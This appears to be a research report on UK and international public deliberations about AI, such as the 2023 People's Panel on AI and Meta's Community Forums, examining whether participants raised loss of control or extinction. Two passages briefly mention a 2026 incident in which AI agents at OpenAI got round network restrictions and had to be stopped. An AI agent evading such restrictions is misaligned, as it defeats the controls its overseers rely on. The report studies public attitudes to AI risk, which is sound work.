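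Connected by Data gives a better clue when it argues that the public can quickly learn about AI. It mentions that some people started with no knowledge, or with only uninformed "fears" about "robots taking over". As with the similar phrase that HERC remembered from the ICO's juries, this most naturally means loss of control. Since the remark describes where members started, they had probably raised the risk themselves. But an organiser made it in passing four months later, and did not say who raised the risk, how many people did, or when.

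It is also harsh to call the fear "uninformed" when a government had just made it one of the two main subjects of an international summit. Members may have got the fear from films and been unable to explain how it could come true, but that would be a reason to tell them what researchers thought about it.

### Four days in London

The panel's organisers chose what its members would see of the summit and the Fringe, though they ran neither event. The sessions therefore count as briefing materials, just as talks by invited witnesses do.

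| Day | At the Fringe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 31 October | Nick Clegg of Meta and the journalist Madhumita Murgia; computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and Chloe Smith MP on the need to discuss AI safety | Talking about AI in daily life; an hour of reflection with Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation |
| Wednesday 1 November | Plenary sessions, including one on public voice and AI | Trying out ChatGPT; talking to scientists at the Hopes and Fears Lab |
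| Thursday 2 November | Sessions on the future of work and on protecting democracy | A recording from the summit; a discussion with four experts on governance |
| Friday 3 November | None listed | Reviewing both events; writing and presenting recommendations |

The panel started with AI that members already knew, such as social media, smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. Davies (2023) argues in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that people who have discussed the rules for familiar technologies can use them as a guide to regulating frontier ones. That works for some rules, since someone who wants to know what a smart speaker records may also want to know what data an AI company uses. But a smart speaker does what its manufacturer wants and has an off switch, so it is a poor guide to systems that escape control.

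Members then went to the British Library to hear Clegg. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reports that Clegg told an event in London that there had been "moral panics" about video games, radio and the bicycle. He thought critics of AI were competing to make the most outlandish predictions. Hogg doesn't name the event, but Connected by Data lists Clegg's Fringe session for the day before the article appeared, so the panel probably heard these remarks. Clegg's examples show that people can overestimate the dangers of a new technology, but not whether they are doing so with AI.

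Shadbolt offered a different reassurance. *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) reports that he said frontier models were not conscious and would not become so, and that "there is nothing at home in the circuits". This might calm someone who feared that AI would resent people, but loss of control doesn't depend on consciousness. A system with no feelings could pursue an aim its developers didn't intend and get round their attempts to stop it.

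So at least one, and probably two, of the four Fringe speakers the panel heard on its first afternoon gave members reasons to be less afraid. The bulletins don't record what Murgia or Birhane told them.

On Wednesday members tried ChatGPT. When one group asked who the prime minister was, it answered Boris Johnson, but warned that its knowledge ended in January 2022. "That really surprised me," one member said (Davies 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*). A facilitator noticed that learning about such limits made people more hopeful, and Tennison and Davies write that AI became "less magical, and more of a tool they could wield".

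The lesson about training data was useful, but it was a weak reason to be less afraid, because developers could remove the limit by connecting the chatbot to a search engine. The RSA's demonstrations five years earlier had the same weakness.

Members spent part of the day at the Hopes and Fears Lab, where they talked to scientists one to one. The topics included health, work, creativity and truth, according to the Kavli Centre (KCESP), which ran the lab. By evening, one member had decided that AI was "not going away" and planned to learn about it instead of hoping it would disappear.

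### Loss of control, on a recording

On Thursday the organisers showed members a recording of the previous day's summit plenary, at which the chairs of the summit's closed discussions reported back. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes this session, the clearest example of anyone raising loss of control with the panel.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises what each group discussed, and the chairs' spoken reports probably followed these summaries fairly closely. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the discussion of loss of control. Her group thought that current AI was relatively easy to control and did not pose an existential risk. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build systems that could substantially evade human control, but they thought there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat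 from future frontier AI.

The group's summary suggests that restricting or even pausing some frontier AI development may be appropriate while safety research continues. It also recommends working out which decisions society should never hand over to AI, to prevent passive loss of control.

Another group, on misuse, reported that the latest models made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to design biological or chemical weapons, and expected this to get worse. Scientists wanted AI to have off switches that could not be removed. A group chaired by Marietje Schaake, of Stanford University, used "existential" in another sense, to describe AI's threat to democracy and human rights. None of the summaries mentions human extinction by name.

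If members watched the full plenary, they heard a government minister give a fairly cautious account of loss of control, with uncertainty on both sides. No earlier exercise is known to have treated the risk nearly as seriously. But this was one of eight reports, and members couldn't ask questions about it because they were watching a recording. They did question experts later that day, including Katie Arthur from the UK's technology department, but Connected by Data says that session was about the roles different institutions should play in governing AI.

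At the end of the day, members wrote a "postcard from the future" describing 2028 if AI was going well. They imagined a more efficient health service, better crop yields, affordable housing and less time in front of screens. The first item listed is that good education about AI has made the future "not frightening", which suggests that some members were still frightened. The exercise gave them no chance to explain what they thought might go wrong.

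### What the panel said about catastrophe

On Friday morning, members reviewed the two events together and listed what they had been glad to hear and what they had wanted to hear more about. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reproduces both lists, which contain the panel's only recorded remark about a catastrophe, a request for practical safety systems to address AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

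The table lists the remarks related to catastrophe, loss of control or the focus of the two events. "Own" means members appear to have raised the matter before anyone mentioned it to them.

| Remark | When | Subject | Own or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears of "robots taking over" | Recalled later, about the start | Loss of control | Probably own |
| Can AI get into the wrong hands? | 25 October | Misuse | Own |
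| What happens when we rely on it every day? | 25 October | Unclear | Own |
| "Aren't we approaching this the wrong way around?" | 1 November | Focus of the debate | Response |
| Glad that the summit's declaration recognised AI safety, and to hear comparisons with nuclear and airline safety | 3 November | Safety in general | Response |
| Wanted practical protection against AI as a weapon of mass destruction | 3 November | Catastrophic misuse | Response |
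| Wanted more on current harms, particularly through social media | 3 November | Focus of the events | Response, on a concern of their own |
| Wanted more on the power of technologists and who should have it | 3 November | Concentrated power | Response |

The remark about mass destruction is about misuse, since a weapon has a user. It came the day after members watched the plenary, where the first of the eight reports was on AI and weapons, so it was probably a response to what they had heard there. But it also builds on the question about "the wrong hands" that they had asked before the week began. It is more demanding than anything on the list of things they were glad to hear, because members had heard people acknowledge the danger and now wanted to know what anyone would do about it.

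They did not say the same about loss of control, although the recording had covered both risks. Misuse may have been easier to accept because everyone knows that people use weapons, whereas even Teo's group could not say whether AI systems would ever evade human control. The speakers on the first day had also given members more reason to doubt loss of control than misuse. Neither explanation is certain, since no one recorded a discussion of the subject.

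At a Fringe session on public voice, members of the People's Panel asked whether things were being approached the wrong way round, and whether the discussion should start from what was good for society instead of from technology. Later, in small groups, they turned this into questions such as where people want to live, how they want to work and whether they need schools. Their objection to starting from technology applies as much to an enthusiastic talk about AI in education as to a discussion of existential risk.

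The members' request for more on current harms is a criticism of the summit, which had deliberately left most of these harms to others. But the members were reviewing the Fringe as well, and in the same list they also asked for more on weapons of mass destruction.

After the panel, Hopkins Van Mil typed up the flip charts and transcribed the sessions for a report on the panel's findings. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, Davies highlights several red lines from that report. Members did not want AI to increase inequality or division, abuse personal data, replace human contact where human contact was best for society, or take over critical roles such as judge or juror. The last red line comes closest to what Teo's group had asked to discuss, which was the decisions society should not hand over to AI. But it is about everyday control, because a ban on AI judges protects the defendant.

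No member quoted in the bulletins or in the panel's chapter of the Fringe report mentions human extinction or describes AI systems escaping control. Janet Wiegold, one of the members, later told Connected by Data that they had been waking up at 3am to write down questions for the next day, but she didn't say what the questions were.

### Seven recommendations

The panel presented its recommendations on Friday afternoon to an audience from industry, government, universities and civil society. The table summarises each recommendation and shows whether it mainly addresses present harms, catastrophic risk or both. Job losses count as a present harm here, although members were also thinking about the next few years.

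| Recommendation | Answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A global governing body of citizens, impartial experts and governments, including the global south | Both | It could deal with social media companies or with frontier AI |
| 2. A UK system of governance centred on citizens, with evidence from experts | Both | It depends which decisions citizens get to make |
| 3. Raising awareness of AI at school, at home and at work | Present harms | Its example of a risk is addiction to social media |
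| 4. Training and support for people whose work changes, perhaps through a fund that employers pay into | Present harms | It is about jobs |
| 5. A continuing national conversation, with the panel kept on | Both | The subjects are left open |
| 6. Working together on a vision of life in which AI meets human needs | Neither directly | It sets a goal and doesn't address a particular danger |
| 7. Openness at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI | Both | It would help people to learn from accidents of any size |

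None of the seven recommendations is aimed only at catastrophic risk. Members had made a request about weapons of mass destruction the same morning, but it did not become a recommendation.

The global body is the most promising of those that could serve both purposes, because models developed in one country can quickly spread to others, as the summit's discussions had stressed. But the Panel recommended only that regulators collaborate, and did not mention powers. To prevent loss of control, a body would need the power to inspect AI companies and order them to stop, whereas sharing good practice might be enough to improve the labelling of AI-made images. Members did want regulation to have force. One, quoted by the AI Fringe, asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?"

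The flight recorder is a clever idea. Companies would keep a protected record of what their AI had done, without giving away trade secrets, and investigators could open it when something went wrong. Members had liked the comparison with airline safety, and this recommendation applies it. A recorder would help after an incident like the one at OpenAI in 2026, in which people stopped the AI agents. But airlines became safer by investigating crashes, and that approach fails if the first serious AI accident is one that nobody can recover from.

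The recommendations that would give citizens more power are the hardest to credit to members alone, because members had heard the idea from several people before they recommended it. Connected by Data campaigns for it, and speakers at the Fringe session on public voice argued for it. The government's summary of Schaake's discussion includes a recommendation to put citizens on government advisory boards. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the plenary that decision-makers had to learn how to hear the public.

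The panel members compared themselves to jurors, whom society already trusts with life-changing decisions. One member didn't want to leave AI to the government or the experts and told the AI Fringe that "they need to come to the middle, and the middle is us". The public could then say when a use of AI had gone too far. The member was demanding democratic control over AI, and assumed that AI would stop when the public told it to.

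### The worst harms, edited out

The Fringe report's chapter on the panel, which Connected by Data edited, leaves out both of Friday's lists, including the request about weapons of mass destruction. It argues that government policy should be judged by whether AI delivers what the public wants from it, rather than by the question "Did we prevent the worst harms?"

The chapter places this argument just after the member's question about approaching things the wrong way round, as if the argument followed from the question. It quotes no member who thought that preventing the worst harms was the wrong test. The lists suggest that at least some members would have wanted policy to pass both tests. Davies came closer to this view in the bulletin on the Friday, when he asked whether future summits could take safety seriously "both in the here-and-now, and for the long-term".

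A chapter in the same report, written from the perspective of industry, calls existential risks important but says they "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence". It concludes that the government should put people's present concerns first while still making provision for existential risks. The same argument would have kept the public out of debates about nuclear weapons, over which few people have any personal influence. It is also an odd position for this report to include, because a few pages later a group of citizens recommends a global governing body with citizens on it.

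The audience on Friday also preferred practical subjects. One audience member told the panel that conversations about the dangers of AI and the need to slow down were important, but that the recommendation on work was especially striking because it was specific and mentioned training and taxes. Antony Walker of the trade association techUK said there had been plenty of input from technologists, business leaders and politicians but not enough "from the people".

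### Was the week balanced?

At the end of Thursday, the independent evaluator praised the team and the panel for their energy and flexibility and called the project highly ambitious. The comment, published by Connected by Data, didn't address whether the choice of sessions had given members a balanced view of the risks.

The timetable suggests that the programme was well balanced on the subjects the Fringe cared about, but covered catastrophic risk in less depth. Members heard from a technology company, journalists, politicians, academics and campaigners, and several of these speakers were critics of the industry. They attended whole sessions on jobs, democracy and public participation, but the only session known to have covered loss of control in any detail was the recording.

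Other events that week might have helped the panel consider loss of control. Connected by Data lists a Fringe discussion on defining AI safety on the Tuesday, and talks the same day by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to humanity. MCTD's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023), a programme published by a Cambridge technology research centre, lists a session on AI safety cultures on the Thursday. The bulletins don't mention the panel going to any of these. Members were travelling to London on Tuesday morning and could not have attended everything, so any absence need not have been a decision to avoid the subject. But the panel's silence about loss of control would have been much more informative if members had spent an hour with someone who took it seriously and another with someone who didn't.

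Facilitators reported that a number of members left with fewer fears and more confidence that they could challenge AI that did not serve their interests. Both results are good if the fears were about hiring software or a chatbot. But the week offered little reason to be less afraid of robots taking over. The relevant material was Shadbolt's remark about consciousness, a chatbot that wrongly named Boris Johnson as prime minister, and a summit report that did not rule out the danger.

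### A panel that kept meeting

The organisers had not planned for the panel to continue, but its members wanted it to. They met monthly on Zoom, and Connected by Data agreed to support them until the end of March 2024, according to its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024). Two members opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023, and others spoke about AI in education. Connected by Data also asked the organisers of future AI summits to run a similar panel alongside each one and pay for it from the event's budget.

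In 2026 a much larger meeting in Edinburgh made a more ambitious version of the panel's fifth recommendation. It brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public for a day of structured discussion. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that they called on the UK government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with permanent funding and a continuing role in decisions. Most of the participants were professionals with a stake in the subject and had not been chosen by lottery. The announcement also cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful say in the government's decisions about AI.

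## Meta's Community Forums on generative AI, from 2023

On 28 and 29 October 2023, the weekend before the Bletchley Park summit, Meta held an online forum on chatbots for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They rated 38 proposals that the organisers had written in advance. The People's Panel, which first met that same week, had only 11 members, but its question let them raise almost anything.

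Meta held two Community Forums in 2022, on climate misinformation and on harassment in virtual reality. After the chatbot forum, it held one on AI agents in 2024, then joined five other companies in a forum that Stanford convened in 2025.

### How Deliberative Polling works

All of the forums on AI used Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s. Fishkin now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran them. The aim, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), is to find out what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue if they had the time and resources to consider it properly. In October 2023 the process had six steps:

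1. The polling company YouGov gave about 4,000 adults in each country a first questionnaire.
2. About a third of them were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these to the forum and put 1,502 in a control group, which would only answer questionnaires.
3. Forum participants received briefing materials, including a 50-page information pack, with arguments for and against the proposals.
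4. They discussed the proposals by video in groups of about ten. Software ran the queue of speakers, gave each one up to 45 seconds and nudged quiet participants to contribute.
5. Each group drafted and ranked questions, and a panel of six experts answered the most popular ones in a plenary session. Steps 4 and 5 took about three hours and happened on both days.
6. Participants and the control group answered the questionnaire again.

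The study included a control group because people's answers can change even when they have learned nothing new. In Brazil, for example, participants rated a proposal to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Their average support fell from 5.08 to 4.02 on a scale of 0 to 10, while the control group's rose from 5.75 to 5.85. The estimated effect of the forum is the participants' change minus the control group's change, or about −1.15 points. This was the largest effect Chang and colleagues found in any country.

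The forum participants and the control group are not fully comparable. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second questionnaire, so the participants were probably keener than the control group. The two groups started with similar opinions in Brazil, Spain and the United States, but in Germany they differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals, although mostly by less than one point.

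Chang and colleagues also say the results apply to each country's general population. But YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, and about 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after its release. Weighting the results by age, gender and education doesn't fully correct for an interest in technology.

There is better evidence that participants reconsidered their views. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) uses Kendall's tau, which compares people in pairs, to measure whether the person who was more favourable to a proposal before the forum was still more favourable afterwards. A score of 1 means that every pair kept its order, and a score near 0 means that the first ranking did not predict the second. The median score was 0.385 in the control group and 0.327 among participants, who scored lower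 on 93% of the 44 opinion questions. The order therefore changed more among participants than in the control group, although the difference was modest.

### Little room for a new worry

The percentages in a deliberative poll cover only the questions the organisers wrote. None of these was about losing control of AI, so the figures would not show that fear even if all 1,545 participants had shared it.

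Participants could raise such a fear in their groups or in a question to the experts, but the software kept moving them through the agenda. Its nudges can suggest the arguments a group has discussed least, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). That probably broadens discussion of the proposals more than it encourages new subjects. Many people also say little. In an earlier poll of American students on the same platform, an average of 28% of participants said nothing about a given agenda item, according to Goyal and colleagues.

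Ranking the questions also filters out unusual concerns, because a question that troubles one person will usually rank below one that interests five. Gelauff and colleagues describe a newer method that combines similar questions from different groups into "Superquestions" for the experts. This saves time, but a question that only one group thought of is unlikely to be included in a Superquestion.

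The software gives participants more freedom in one way than the RSA's jurors had, since no facilitator reminds them of the question on the wall. It also produces full transcripts, whereas the RSA relied on summaries, so someone could search the discussions of all 166 small groups and count how often people mentioned AI escaping control. Chang and colleagues left the participants' arguments for later reports.

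### What participants thought of chatbots

The first day was about how chatbots should offer guidance and advice. The second was about how they should interact with people and help people interact with each other. Chang and colleagues sort the proposals under 12 questions, and the table gives one proposal for each question, with the percentage of participants who supported it after the forum.

| Subject | Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
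|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are talking to a bot when they first register | 43 | 49 | 45 | 39 |
| Sources | Rely on global authorities such as the World Health Organization | 77 | 84 | 83 | 65 |
| Perspectives | Draw on national organisations, unless they violate human rights or marginalise groups | 61 | 70 | 68 | 62 |
| Past conversations | Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
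| Online activity | Use it with the user's permission | 83 | 58 | 80 | 71 |
| Predictability | Let users control how predictable a chatbot is | 69 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| Offensive topics | Make chatbots predictable and inoffensive by default | 73 | 66 | 66 | 67 |
| Intended use | Keep a chatbot built for a task to that task | 52 | 59 | 62 | 68 |
| Human likeness | Make chatbots as human-like as possible if the user is informed | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 |
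| Emotion | Let chatbots use emotional cues if the user is informed | 68 | 76 | 69 | 61 |
| Romance | Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| Other relationships | Let chatbots help if the other person knows | 57 | 62 | 54 | 52 |

Participants strongly preferred options in which people knew what the chatbot was doing. In Brazil, 83% would let it use past conversations if the user knew and could delete them, but only 30% would allow this without the user's knowledge. The organisers had already identified secrecy as a risk, since they wrote "if the user is informed" into many of the proposals. The gap shows that participants cared about secrecy too, but not whether they would have raised it unprompted.

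The next table shows how some opinions changed, with the percentage who agreed before and after the forum.

| Statement or proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |
| Chatbots should be human-like | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| Chatbots should be as human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
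| Chatbots should use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Chatbots repeat biases in their training data | 48 → 51 | 56 → 60 | 53 → 64 | 57 → 69 |

Participants became more positive about AI overall, but also more likely to think it was biased. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, credits the first change to informed discussion. She may be right, but Chang and colleagues give no control group figures for overall views of AI. The share of participants who had used a chatbot also rose by between 7 and 12 percentage points, and some may have become more positive about AI because they found chatbots useful.

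Participants were divided over human-like chatbots in every country except Spain, where opinion moved from narrowly against to clearly in favour. Support rose in all four countries when the proposal said that users would be informed, but the rise was significantly larger than in the control group only in Spain.

Most of the forum's effects were small. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals in each of four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant, and about seven would be expected by chance. Meta's announcement of the results, Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, makes the effects sound larger by saying that perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%". That figure matches the rise in the share of German participants who could correctly say what a chatbot "hallucination" was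 (a false answer that the chatbot presents as fact), which is a gain in knowledge rather than a change of perspective.

### The risks on the questionnaire

The organisers introduced risks through the proposals, statements that participants could agree or disagree with, and a short quiz based on the briefing materials.

| Risk | How organisers raised it | How participants responded |
|---|---|---|
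| Bias | A statement about training data; proposals about organisations that marginalise groups | Agreement that chatbots repeat biases rose in all four countries |
| False information | Statements about wrong answers and fake news; a quiz question about hallucinations | Agreement that chatbots spread fake news fell from 41% to 32% in Brazil and barely changed elsewhere |
| Loss of privacy | A statement about personal information; proposals about past conversations and online activity | Agreement that chatbots raise privacy concerns rose everywhere, most of all in Germany, from 59% to 69% |
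| Undisclosed AI | Proposals about how often a bot must identify itself and about secret help with relationships | No more than 5% in any country thought that a bot never needed to identify itself |
| Emotional reliance | Proposals about romance and about drawing out a user's "deepest thoughts and feelings" | More than 70% wanted to rule out romance, but majorities would let chatbots draw out feelings if the user was informed |
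| Offensive answers | Proposals about jokes and edgy characters | Most wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default |
| Weaker thinking | A statement that students would lose the ability to think critically | Agreement fell in all four countries |

The organisers raised all of these risks, however strongly participants felt about them, with the possible exception of job loss. Chang and colleagues write in their conclusion that participants highlighted job displacement, privacy violations and misinformation, but job displacement does not appear in any of the proposals or statements. The nearest statement presented automation as a benefit that saves companies time and resources. Participants may have brought up jobs themselves, as they had in the Royal Society's dialogue and the RSA's jury, but the briefing pack or an expert could have mentioned jobs first.

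No proposal or statement in the report or its appendix concerns AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. The word "unpredictable" appears in several of them, but it refers to a chatbot that gives edgy, surprising answers. A large majority said that users should control how unpredictable a chatbot is, by which they meant a setting that users could adjust.

The proposal to keep a chatbot to its task was about whether a chatbot built for one purpose should answer questions about something else. It too could be read as a safety measure, since it limits what an AI system can do, but the company would set the limit, and participants had no reason to discuss what would happen if the chatbot went beyond it.

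### What people said in the groups

The published extracts from the 2023 discussions are short. Democracy Technologies, a publication that sent an observer, describes a group discussing whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots. The first speaker had no objection and mentioned the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI voice assistant. Another found the idea creepy but thought it might be less harmful than prostitution. The film ends with the AI systems outgrowing people and leaving them, which could have prompted a discussion of control, but the speaker mentioned it only as an example of romance.

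The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) wrote the educational materials and analysed a sample of the discussions. It reports that participants debated whether chatbots should follow local or international views, and whether any values were universal. Participants in Germany and Spain thought an ethical and universal code was critical for deploying AI safely. "Safely" is vague here, and BIT doesn't quote anyone explaining which dangers they had in mind.

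None of these extracts mentions a catastrophe. That is weak evidence about 1,545 people, because BIT's summary quotes participants only twice, once about sources and once about how much the speaker had learned. The groups' questions to the experts would be more useful, since similar questions revealed that the RSA's jurors worried about losing control of AI. Chang and colleagues explain how groups agreed on their questions but don't list the questions.

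### Who set the agenda

Meta paid for the 2023 forum and chose the four countries. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta's generative AI and governance teams picked the topics with Stanford. Stanford ran the discussions and analysed the results, and an advisory committee checked the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. Meta therefore had much more direct influence over what was discussed than DeepMind is known to have had over the RSA's jury, though not over how participants answered.

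Meta says on its page *Community Forums at Meta* that a forum topic must be significant, involve difficult trade-offs, and have several possible solutions that affect more than one product. Loss of control over AI would meet all three criteria. But Meta also wants the results to inform its products and policies, and it can act more easily on an opinion about chat histories than on a fear that nobody could stop a future AI system.

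Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), which announced the forum that June, described its purpose more broadly than the October agenda, which was about sources, privacy, manners and romance. It said companies give AI models "values" that can help protect against bias and "unintended consequences". "Unintended consequences" could have included AI that pursues aims its developers never intended.

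Within days of the forum's end, Nick Clegg, who had announced it for Meta, compared fears about AI to old "moral panics". His opinion doesn't show how the topics were chosen, and nothing in Chang and colleagues' report suggests that Meta or Stanford considered loss of control and rejected it. A simpler explanation for the choice of topics is that Meta had a new chatbot and wanted to know how people would like it to behave.

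Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that before governments select participants, they often limit how far a deliberation can go. The same problem arises with companies, which are less accountable to the public. Meta had made no commitment to act on the results, and some participants were confused about why it was consulting them. However, an earlier forum, which discussed harassment in 2022, had led Meta to offer people who build its virtual worlds a tool that automatically detects speech.

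### AI agents, October 2024

A year later, Meta and Stanford held a second forum on generative AI, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa and a control group of 1,033. Its subject was AI agents, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) defines as AI that performs actions for the user in response to prompts. The guiding questions were how agents and users should interact, and how agents should take the initiative and tailor what they do to each user.

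Participants considered 19 proposals, which CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes briefly:

- Memory: participants wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembered their behaviour and preferences, and not have this as the default.
- Personalisation: they wanted reminders that an agent could tailor their experience.
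- Tasks: they wanted agents to be open about what they had done, and to ask clarifying questions before producing anything.
- Human likeness: they wanted to know when an agent was responding to their emotions in a human-like way.
- Relationships: they were more willing to accept an agent's help with a real-life relationship if the other person knew.
- Education: they wanted people to learn about AI before using it.

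CDDRL gives few figures. The share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%, and in several countries many more people saw AI as beneficial after the forum. Fewer agreed that "more proactive" agents are intrusive. Fewer also thought that AI would make people feel less lonely, but in 2023 agreement with a similar statement had risen in all four countries, slightly in some and substantially in others.

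*Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants favoured human-like agents that can respond to emotional cues. They were apparently more enthusiastic than most of the 2023 participants, but the two groups came from different countries and considered different proposals, so the difference doesn't show that opinion changed.

The organisers had again raised privacy, consent and secrecy, but control was more pressing with agents than with chatbots, because an agent that goes wrong may already have sent an email or spent money rather than just given a bad answer. CDDRL reports that most participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks by themselves if they couldn't see what the agents were doing.

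This concern is still about everyday control: worried users want to see what an agent has done on their behalf, and a better activity log would largely solve the problem. CDDRL's summary doesn't mention agents escaping their developers' control or causing extinction, but it covers the proposals in only a few paragraphs and leaves the participants' reasoning to future reports.

### Six companies and one forum, 2025

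Stanford convened the first Industry-Wide Forum in November 2025, with 503 people in the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" The second is a question that market researchers might ask. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said in its announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, that the forum would improve "product market fit", build trust and support industry standards.

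The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which organises public input into AI, also advised the companies. It had surveyed more than a thousand people to inform the forum, and CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that they were cautious about letting AI act independently for them. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* asks what "leeway and limits" agents should have when they act on behalf of users. The phrase "on behalf of users" suggests an agent that is at least trying to do what somebody wants, though someone worried about loss of control could also ask what happens if an agent ignores its limits.

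Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk work but wary of letting them handle complex medical or financial tasks. They became more open to those uses if agents had to protect privacy and ask for approval before completing an action, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

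Requiring approval before an agent acts is a sensible safeguard against mistakes such as buying the wrong plane ticket, but it only works if the agent asks and then waits for the answer. The agents that got round network restrictions at OpenAI in 2026 show that people can't assume an agent will do so, but this happened months after the forum.

The same month, Meta held a separate forum on wearable technology with 550 people in the same two countries. Participants discussed how expectations of privacy would change as such devices became common, and who should set the rules. Stanford has announced a 2026 Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents. Siu says it will involve more companies and cover a wider range of subjects, but the announcement doesn't list the new subjects.

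## How often loss of control and extinction came up, and who raised them

On a strict reading of the record, loss of control came up in two of the six exercises and extinction in none. On a broad reading, loss of control came up in five and extinction in two. The two counts for loss of control differ because the meaning or origin of a few remarks is uncertain. No exercise's recommendations named either risk.

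### Nine search terms

The search covers nine terms: "extinction", "existential", "take over", "out of control", "Terminator", "robot", "general AI", "superintelligence" and "switch off". Close variants such as "taking over" and "robotics" also count. For "out of control", the variants include relinquishing, retaining or maintaining control, since people can worry about losing control without using that phrase.

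A hit survives if the passage is about AI acting outside anyone's control, or about AI killing everyone. The rule discards it in four cases:

- a machine is only doing a job or task that people used to do
- the speaker wants to see, refuse or overrule a particular system
- somebody is using an obedient machine against other people
- the word is part of a name or just describes a piece of equipment

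A passage that could fairly mean either everyday control or loss of control is unclear, and enters only the broad count.

The first three exercises produced these results:

| Term, with variants | Ipsos MORI | RSA | ICO and The Alan Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, existential, superintelligence, switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take over | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of control | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminator | 0 | 2 | 0 |
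| Robot | About 40 | 0 | 0 |
| General AI | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Hits clearly about loss of control | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All six uses of "take over" in the Royal Society's dialogue concern jobs, activities or care. In one, a Birmingham participant offered reassurance that medical tools were "not being created to take over what humans should do". Most of the robots mentioned are home carers or, in a survey question, soldiers. One Londoner worried that people would lose some of their humanity "if we all learn from robots", but was talking about a neighbour's child who spent too much time with screens.

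The three remaining hits in the RSA's report come from two questions, because the executive summary repeats the question about the Terminator. The zeros for the ICO's juries apply to the interim report, which refers readers to a longer report for the full breakdown of jurors' answers.

Neither loss of control nor extinction clearly comes up in the main report on the Biometrics Council, the proposals and statements in Meta's report, or the published quotations from the People's Panel. The word "existential" does appear in accounts of the summit and of the Fringe's aims.

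A word search can also miss the most interesting remarks, so finding them requires reading the reports in full. None of the nine terms appears in the RSA juror's question about AI that learns in an unintended way, or in the Birmingham participant's question about a machine that changes the ethics it was taught.

Another RSA juror asked what would happen if a machine learned its way to outcomes that people found "morally impermissible". The juror's example was a system that found left-handed people more likely to default on loans. A bank could stop using such a system, so the question doesn't count as a concern about loss of control, although without the example it could be read as being about an AI with values of its own.

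### The six exercises side by side

| Exercise | Risks organisers put forward | Risks participants raised | Loss of control | Extinction | Who raised it | In the recommendations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning dialogue | Error, biased data, robots that act for themselves | Job loss, lost skills, obedient machines | Unclear | None | Participants | None requested |
| RSA jury | Opaque, unfair or unaccountable decisions | Job loss, hacking, malicious use | Yes | Unclear | Participants | No |
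| ICO juries | Wrong or unexplained decisions | Job loss and hacking, as recalled later | Yes, as recalled later | None | Probably participants | No |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council | Surveillance, bias, misuse of data, weak oversight | Exclusion through illness or disability, growing used to surveillance | Unclear | None | A participant | No |
| People's Panel on AI | Misuse, loss of control, harm to jobs and democracy | AI in the wrong hands, job loss, manipulated information | Yes | Unclear | Loss of control: probably participants, then organisers; extinction: organisers | No |
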